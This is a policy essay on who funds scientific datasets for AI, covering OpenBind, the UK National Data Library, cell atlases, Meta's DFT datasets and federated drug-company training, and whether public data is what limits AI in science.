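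The science department worked with Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs programmes for donors, to find out which datasets to build. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Science Datasets* invited four-page proposals by January 2026. It sensibly asked applicants to estimate the cost, say what result would justify scaling up, propose a benchmark and explain who would maintain the data. Up to 25 winners would receive £500 each (or £250, according to the Q&A on the same page), and up to ten would later receive £5,000 each. Renaissance Philanthropy would therefore pay at most £62,500 in prizes. DeBenedictis and colleagues thought that planning a single dataset properly would take $1–5 million. Winners get help finding funders, but the call doesn't pay for any measurements.

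OpenBind is the closest British equivalent to the Protein Data Bank (PDB). It measures how small molecules attach to proteins, which the PDB covers unevenly. Automated equipment makes candidate compounds, and scientists at Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility in Oxfordshire, soak them into protein crystals to see where they bind. Separate tests measure how tightly they bind. The UK government's science department contributed £8 million, according to Cherwell (2026), an Oxford student newspaper.

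The first release, in May 2026, is free to researchers anywhere. *OpenBind's First Public Release* (2026) reports 925 binding events from 699 compounds, with binding strengths for 601 of the compounds. All the data concern one protein from the virus EV-A71, a cause of hand, foot and mouth disease, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model*. If the whole £8 million had gone on this release, each binding event would have cost less than £9,000, far below the usual $100,000 for a PDB structure. The comparison favours OpenBind, though, because studying a new compound in a protein that already crystallises reliably is much easier than studying a new protein, and because Diamond already had its X-ray source.

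OpenBind's speed is the larger question. Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* (2026) reports that the team produced 800 high-quality measurements in seven months. At that rate, OpenBind would need about eight years to match the 11,016 examples that Ferreira de Freitas and Schapira took from the PDB. It plans to speed up and to add many more proteins, and it needs to do both. Measurements of hundreds of compounds on one protein can train a model to predict how small chemical changes affect binding, but they provide little information about the protein families that are poorly covered in the PDB.

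The UK government has committed over £100 million to the National Data Library, which it launched in June 2026. Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) describes it as a transformation of data.gov.uk, the existing website for public-sector data. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* argues for such a library on the grounds that poor access to public data stalls research and holds back the use of AI, and that Britain could be the first country to fix this. The argument is strong for medical and social research, since health and education records already exist and would be very expensive to collect again. But the library doesn't help chemists who need measurements that nobody has made.

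Even reorganising old data is difficult. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, built a trial version of the library from more than 100,000 public datasets. Horton (2026) reports in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* that the trial raised serious concerns about whether the data were ready.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department responsible for all this, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, three and a half years after its creation. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), reports that science went to the business department, AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and digital policy to the culture department. In August a parliamentary committee was still asking for details of the government's plans for science, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT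 limbo, say MPs* (2026). The closure came at an awkward time for OpenBind, which had finished what its leaders call the foundation phase and was looking for money to expand.

### The cell atlases

Foundations have concentrated on cell atlases, large collections of measurements of individual cells. For most atlases, scientists sequence the RNA copied from active genes to find out which genes each cell is using.

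The Human Cell Atlas, an international consortium founded in 2016, aims to map every type of cell in the human body. By November 2024 its members had profiled more than 100 million cells from over 10,000 people. Governments and foundations, including the Wellcome Trust and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, pay for the work through many separate grants, so no single budget shows its total cost. Laboratories mostly study the tissues that interest them and share the results in common formats, much as crystallographers did with the PDB. Anyone can download most of the processed data, though privacy rules restrict access to some of the donors' raw genetic sequences.

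The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, also commissions data directly. Through its Billion Cells Project, announced in February 2025, it set out to measure a billion cells for training AI models and to share the data openly. It did not give a total cost in the announcement. The partners include 10x Genomics and Ultima Genomics, which sell the equipment for such experiments and stand to gain if datasets of a billion cells become normal.

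The same month, the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, opened its Virtual Cell Atlas with more than 300 million cells. A start-up now called Tahoe Therapeutics contributed about a third of these from new experiments. Its dataset, Tahoe-100M, records how 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines responded to some 1,100 drug treatments. Such perturbation data are valuable because they show what a drug changes, whereas an ordinary atlas only shows cells as they are. Tahoe put no restrictions on reuse, even by competitors. Arc obtained the remaining 200 million cells by having AI agents find and reprocess sequencing files that other laboratories had already placed in public archives, so even this privately funded atlas depends largely on earlier research grants.

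### Meta's calculations

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has given away two very large datasets of calculations about atoms, made with a quantum-mechanical method called density functional theory (DFT). A chemist enters the type and position of every atom in a molecule or crystal, and the program estimates how the electrons are arranged, then gives the total energy and the force on each atom. Chemists use the energy to tell which arrangements of atoms are stable, and the forces to predict how the atoms will move next.

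DFT calculations become much slower as the number of atoms grows. A neural network trained on enough of them can estimate the same energies and forces thousands of times faster, which lets chemists simulate larger systems for longer. But the network also learns any errors in the DFT approximation, which only experiments can reveal.

Barroso-Luque and colleagues at Meta released Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) in October 2024, with more than 110 million calculations on inorganic materials. Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) followed in May 2025, with over 100 million calculations on molecules of up to 350 atoms. OMol25 took about six billion processor-hours. That would cost $60 million at one US cent per hour, a low price for rented computing. Meta ran much of the work on spare capacity in its data centres when fewer people were using its apps, so its cost was probably lower. Both datasets are free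 to use, including commercially, if users credit the source.

Public institutions contributed a great deal to both. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory, co-led OMol25 with Meta, and scientists at Los Alamos and several universities helped decide which molecules to include. OMat24 builds on the Materials Project, which Berkeley has run with the department's money since 2011. The project calculates the properties of known and predicted materials and publishes them in a free database. Meta mostly used the project's calculation settings but chose a newer approximation for the inner electrons of each atom, so researchers cannot simply combine the energies in the two datasets. Many of OMat24's starting structures came from Alexandria, another open database. Publicly funded researchers had spent more than a decade working out which calculations were useful before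 Meta repeated them on a vast scale.

Meta's interest may not last. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, the research laboratory behind both datasets. The licences let others keep and use copies whatever Meta decides, but if Meta stopped, extending the datasets would require another sponsor with spare computing capacity.

### What private funders leave out

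| Effort | Who pays | New or existing data | Who may use it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | US agencies, with help from companies | Mostly existing | Rules still unclear | National laboratories, on annual budgets |
| OpenBind | UK government | New | Anyone | Diamond and its partners |
| National Data Library | UK government | Existing | Varies by dataset | UK government |
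| Human Cell Atlas | Governments and foundations | New, from many laboratories | Anyone, with some privacy limits | The consortium |
| Billion Cells Project | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and partners | New | Anyone | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| Virtual Cell Atlas | Arc Institute and Tahoe | One-third new | Anyone | Arc Institute |
| OMat24 and OMol25 | Meta, with public laboratories | New calculations | Anyone | Meta |
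| Materials Project | US Energy Department | New calculations | Anyone | Berkeley |

Meta and Tahoe both paid for data that rivals could copy, so the claim that companies won't do this is too broad. Meta sells neither drugs nor batteries, so it loses nothing when a chemical company uses OMol25, and the release brings prestige and outside researchers who improve the models. Tahoe's release advertised its method of testing drugs on many cell lines at once, which it can use again for data it keeps. Equipment makers that help pay for open data gain customers. A company whose main asset is the dataset itself has no such reason to share it, which suggests that the claim still holds for such companies.

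Private donors have also favored data that were becoming cheap to produce. Sequencing costs have fallen for two decades, and Meta already owned the computers. OpenBind needs crystals, chemists and a national X-ray source for every batch. Its first release holds fewer than a thousand binding events, while the other datasets hold tens or hundreds of millions of entries. The entries are not comparable one for one, but the gap helps explain why donors who want a very large dataset choose cells or calculations. A government that funded another cell atlas or another hundred million DFT calculations would risk paying for data it could have received free.

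The need for upkeep is a weaker argument for public funding than it may seem. A finished set of calculations needs little more than storage, which volunteers or universities can provide. But an archive that takes in new results needs permanent staff, and donors tend to prefer starting projects to maintaining them. Governments have kept the PDB running for half a century, yet Britain abolished the department that funded OpenBind within three months of OpenBind's first release, and the White House has proposed to stop managing most of the Energy Department's environmental data. Public funding lasts only if somebody protects it from reorganisations, perhaps by sharing the cost among several countries, as the PDB's partners do.

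The largest gap is in fields that no donor or company cares about. The private datasets in this section cover cells, molecules and materials, where investors hope for drugs and batteries. Atmospheric measurement has no comparable private sponsor. If Congress let the Energy Department close its facility, a company could train a weather model on the old records, but it would have little reason to take over the instruments and publish new measurements.

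## Is a lack of public data what holds AI science back?

All this spending rests on the belief that scientists could do more with AI if they had more public data. Some people who build and use the models disagree, and blame weak models, too little computing power, data that companies keep private, or laboratories that are too slow at testing the models' predictions. If they are right, even a well-made dataset that is free to everyone could change little.

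### Better models and more computing power

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, has argued for years that existing data can yield much more. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, he said in November 2024 that there was "still a lot of juice to be squeezed" from it, and Isomorphic was focusing on algorithms instead of building laboratories. *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic’s $600 million raise, AI, and healthcare’s future* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that he cited AlphaFold as proof that an inventive design can get more out of the same data. By May 2026, Isomorphic had raised another $2.1 billion, and Hassabis named computing power as the obvious near-term need, according to *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’* (Garfinkle, 2026).

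Hassabis is closer to the dataset advocates than this suggests. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls the 150,000 or so structures behind AlphaFold "just about enough", and one of his three tests for a suitable problem is whether it has enough data or a simulator that can produce some. An essay from Google DeepMind (2024) lists generating large scientific datasets among the main opportunities for AI in science. Isomorphic buys data, collects some of its own and gets more from its partners in the drug industry. A company with those sources can reasonably say that data is not its main problem, but a university chemist without such partners may be stuck for lack of it.

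Carlos Outeiral, a computational biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold paper before publication, thinks progress has slowed because of the way the models work. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind drugs, DNA and other molecules, but these predictions are much less trustworthy. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Outeiral (2026) reaches this view partly by ruling out shortages of data and computing power. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) grew from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to about 240,000, and companies with billions of dollars could presumably have bought more data if they needed it. Training AlphaFold 2 would take about 50,000 hours on one A100 chip, or $80,000 at 2026 prices. Outeiral instead blames the models' dependence on coevolution, the linked mutations that give clues about which parts of a protein touch, because a drug molecule has no ancestors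 and therefore no record of such mutations.

The weak part of this argument is its process of elimination. The number of entries less than doubled, from 140,000 to 240,000, and many of the new ones nearly duplicate older ones, so this growth is weak evidence about what a large body of different data would do. Isomorphic raised its outside money only in 2025 and 2026, so any data it bought has had little time to produce results.

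Outeiral has better evidence that the models have not learned enough physics. In one experiment, researchers took CDK2, an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket, and changed every amino acid lining the pocket to glycine, the smallest one. This removed the chemical groups that hold ATP, yet AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still put ATP in the same place. The researchers then filled the pocket with bulky amino acids, and the models still placed ATP inside, with its atoms overlapping the protein's.

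This may also be why, as Naef and Bronstein report, accuracy on complexes depends strongly on how closely they resemble the training examples. A model that understood the forces between atoms could manage without a similar example, while a model that doesn't needs examples close to every case it will meet. Outeiral sees both as ways forward, but admits that people have preached physics for years without making it work. The alternative is to measure, on an industrial scale, what evolution left no record of. Outeiral therefore ends up wanting new data too, and singles out OpenBind, the British project on drug binding, as a promising source. (Charlotte Deane, a senior OpenBind investigator, supervised Outeiral's doctorate.)

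Some recent models have improved without a large new public collection of structures. Isomorphic's latest system, IsoDDE, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the cases least like its training data. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose Columbia University laboratory helps develop OpenFold, told Scientific American that Isomorphic must have done something quite novel. But Isomorphic has published few details, and Outeiral points out that outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the system's design and how much from the company's private data.

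Biohub (2026), the research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund, is more open. It trained a language model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and released it with a structure predictor, ESMFold2. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* (2026), the researcher Sergey Ovchinnikov calls its predictions of interacting proteins impressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, with laboratory evidence of binding for five targets. These results support Hassabis's claim that old data holds more than people have extracted. They also relied heavily on sequences and structures that the public had already paid for.

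### Data that companies keep private

Drug companies have spent decades determining how candidate drugs sit in their target proteins, and they keep most of the results secret. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, only about 10,600 structures in the public Protein Data Bank (PDB) contain an approved or experimental drug. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* quotes John Karanicolas, head of computational drug discovery at AbbVie, as saying that companies have exactly the data the PDB is missing. If he is right, companies already hold much of the data that governments are thinking of paying for.

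Nine companies have joined a consortium that trains models on such data without sharing it. Apheris, which supplies the software, calls the method federated learning. In the first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda each installed OpenFold3, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on their own secure computers. Each company trained its copy on its own structures for a few minutes, then sent out only the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers. A central server combined the five sets of changes and sent back an updated model for the next round. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that the training ran for nearly a month on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Before training started, the companies had to agree on a file format, quality thresholds and a way to keep one company's test structures out of another's training data.

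Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the companies trained the model on more than 20,000 private structures and tested it on 1,056 that they had held back. The share of drugs placed within about two ångströms of their true position rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of predictions that got the contacts between drug and protein right rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The shared model beat the best public model by 10 or 11 percentage points and also beat every version trained on one company's data alone.

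This is the most direct evidence so far that data limits these models, because the companies started from an existing model and changed its training data. It also shows that public benchmarks can overstate how well models work. AlphaFold 3 places more than 75% of drugs correctly on a standard public test, whereas the best public model placed only about 37% correctly on the companies' structures. However, Apheris, which sells the software, produced the figures. The test structures also came from the same five companies as the training data, so the gain may be smaller on proteins that none of them has studied. Even with roughly three times as many relevant structures to learn from, the companies' model misplaced more than half of the drugs.

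Before these results, the structural biologist David Wych predicted that pooling company data would make little difference. Wych's complaint in *AlphaFold Has a Data Problem* is about the kind of data. Crystallographers usually freeze their crystals to about −175 °C, whereas drugs act on warm, moving proteins surrounded by water. They also deposit a model fitted to the X-ray measurements, and on average the model disagrees with those measurements by about 25%. The federated results count against Wych's prediction but don't resolve this complaint, because the 1,056 test structures presumably have the same limitations as the training structures. Wych would rather train models on the X-ray measurements themselves, which is close to Chou's plan to use the haze that crystallographers discard.

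Pooling existing data is far cheaper than measuring everything again. Running eighty chips for a month would cost less than $300,000 at $5 per chip-hour, though the companies' staff time must have added a good deal. OpenBind's first structures cost at most £9,000 each, and at that rate 20,000 new ones would cost up to £180 million. But the consortium's members own the trained model and have no plans to release it, so the public gains nothing directly. A government could offer to pay for a public version, or for the release of structures from abandoned drug projects. Nobody has published a price for either. Companies might sell results they no longer need for little, but they would probably refuse to sell those behind a drug still in development.

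Some drug companies are willing to help pay for open data. EMBL's *Powering drug discovery through AI-ready protein–ligand data* describes LIGAND-AI, a European public-private project with 18 partners, led by Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium. The project will measure how drug-like molecules bind to thousands of human proteins and publish the results. A company can support this work without revealing which molecules it is working on, and the project can choose proteins that no company has had a reason to study.

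### Do cell models improve with more data?

Cell biology is the best field in which to check whether large datasets are enough, because foundations and companies have already paid for huge cell atlases. They hope to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change, but the early tests went badly.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines. The data came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining 62 pairs. None beat a rule that adds the effects of the two single changes. For genes not altered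 in the training data, none consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a guess that every change has the average effect.

That study also bears on which data to fund. Giving the linear model gene information that other models had learned from cell atlases helped only slightly, while information learned from perturbation data helped more. An atlas of undisturbed cells shows which genes tend to be active together, but many causes could produce the same pattern.

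DenAdel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dataset size by training many models on different fractions of a collection of 22.2 million cells. Performance tended to level off well before the models had seen the whole collection. The essay *Biotech’s AI Revolution Will Be Won in the Lab*, which discusses the study, argues that the winners in drug discovery will be specialised models trained on data their makers produced and understand. The study's result weakens the case for funding a billion-cell atlas, although a better model might keep learning from data that present ones can't use.

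The Arc Institute tried to give the field its own version of CASP, the blind contest for predicting protein structures. For its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, it silenced 300 genes one at a time in human stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received the results for 150 genes, used another 50 to check their progress and had to predict the last 100. During the contest, entrants found that they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions without making them more realistic. Arc had good new data and a large prize, but no settled measure of a good prediction like the one protein scientists had spent decades developing.

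The choice of measure also explains part of the early failure. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) found that some common scores barely distinguish a good prediction from simply predicting the average. Deep-learning models beat simple baselines on scores that make this distinction well. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole et al., 2026) compared more than 600 models. Some still lost to simple baselines, but others clearly improved predictions for both genetic changes and drugs. With enough data, the best models approached the limit of what anyone could predict from such experiments.

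The newer results overturn the claim that deep learning adds nothing here, but they don't support the idea that data from more cells of any kind is enough. Perturbation data has worked better so far, and someone has to run experiments to produce it. A funder would also do well to pay for an agreed test before paying for data on another hundred million cells.

### Predictions that outrun the laboratory

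The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns that AI predictions will be of little use unless scientists can run many more experiments. It recommends investing in automated laboratories that researchers can use remotely, in fields from materials science to neuroscience. On this view, a model that proposes a thousand promising molecules mostly adds to the backlog of a laboratory that can test only ten a month.

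Codreanu and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a queue in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These answers are impressions, and a backlog can also grow because AI makes weak ideas easy to produce. In that case, better training data might shorten the queue by helping scientists discard bad ideas before testing them in the lab.

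Advocates of self-driving labs want software to choose experiments and robots to carry them out. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the lab had made no new materials, partly because its software had misread the X-ray results. The robots worked quickly, but someone still had to identify what they had made. Public data still helped, because the team drew its targets from the Materials Project's database and from calculations at Google DeepMind.

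Hassabis wants to avoid the queue by moving most of the search for new drugs onto computers. He hopes to use the laboratory mainly to confirm results, according to Dunn in *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*. Hassabis told Garfinkle that Isomorphic would no doubt build automated laboratories eventually, but first needed to work out which steps were worth automating.

Clinical trials are the slowest step, taking years because patients need time to get better or worse, and most drugs that enter them fail. Isomorphic, founded in 2021, had not brought a drug into trials by May 2026. Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, an interview with Isomorphic's Max Jaderberg, argues that as drug design gets faster, the industry will have to rethink trials and find ways for regulators to use predictions of toxicity. A public dataset can't make patients respond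 sooner, but it could help drug designers drop toxic candidates earlier. However, much of the relevant evidence comes from failed projects whose results companies hold.

Michael Frumkin of Google's Accelerated Science team has made the strongest case for putting laboratories before datasets. In the Federation of American Scientists' *AI for science*, the science-policy specialist Tom Kalil reports Frumkin's view that the capacity to generate data is worth more than any fixed dataset, if it is fast, flexible and able to handle many samples. Researchers often don't know at the start what a model should predict. They may train a model, find that it is good at predicting something useless, and need different measurements that a finished dataset can't supply. With the cell models, for example, researchers collected data on tens of millions of undisturbed cells before they learned that perturbation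 data was more useful.

If every user orders a different measurement, however, the results may not add up to a dataset that anyone else can train on. DeBenedictis, whose Federation memo proposes large public datasets, wants to pair shared datasets and contests with a facility that can produce new data on demand, according to Kalil. Organisers could then test a model on measurements taken after it was trained, and choose the next samples where its predictions are least certain.

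Both camps would therefore buy much of the same equipment. A chemist who wants to check a model's predictions about drug binding needs the same robots, X-ray beam and binding tests that OpenBind uses to build its dataset. The camps disagree over who chooses the samples and what happens to the results. Someone building a dataset would spread the equipment's time across neglected proteins and publish everything. Someone with a backlog of predictions to test would start with the most promising candidates and might keep the results private. A public facility could reserve time for both and require users to make their measurements public after an embargo.

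Both camps also care about speed. Outeiral reports that OpenBind aims for a couple of thousand new structures a week at full scale, compared with fewer than 30 a week for its first release. At full scale, it would pass the federated project's 20,000 private structures within about three months, which would take more than a decade at the first release's rate.
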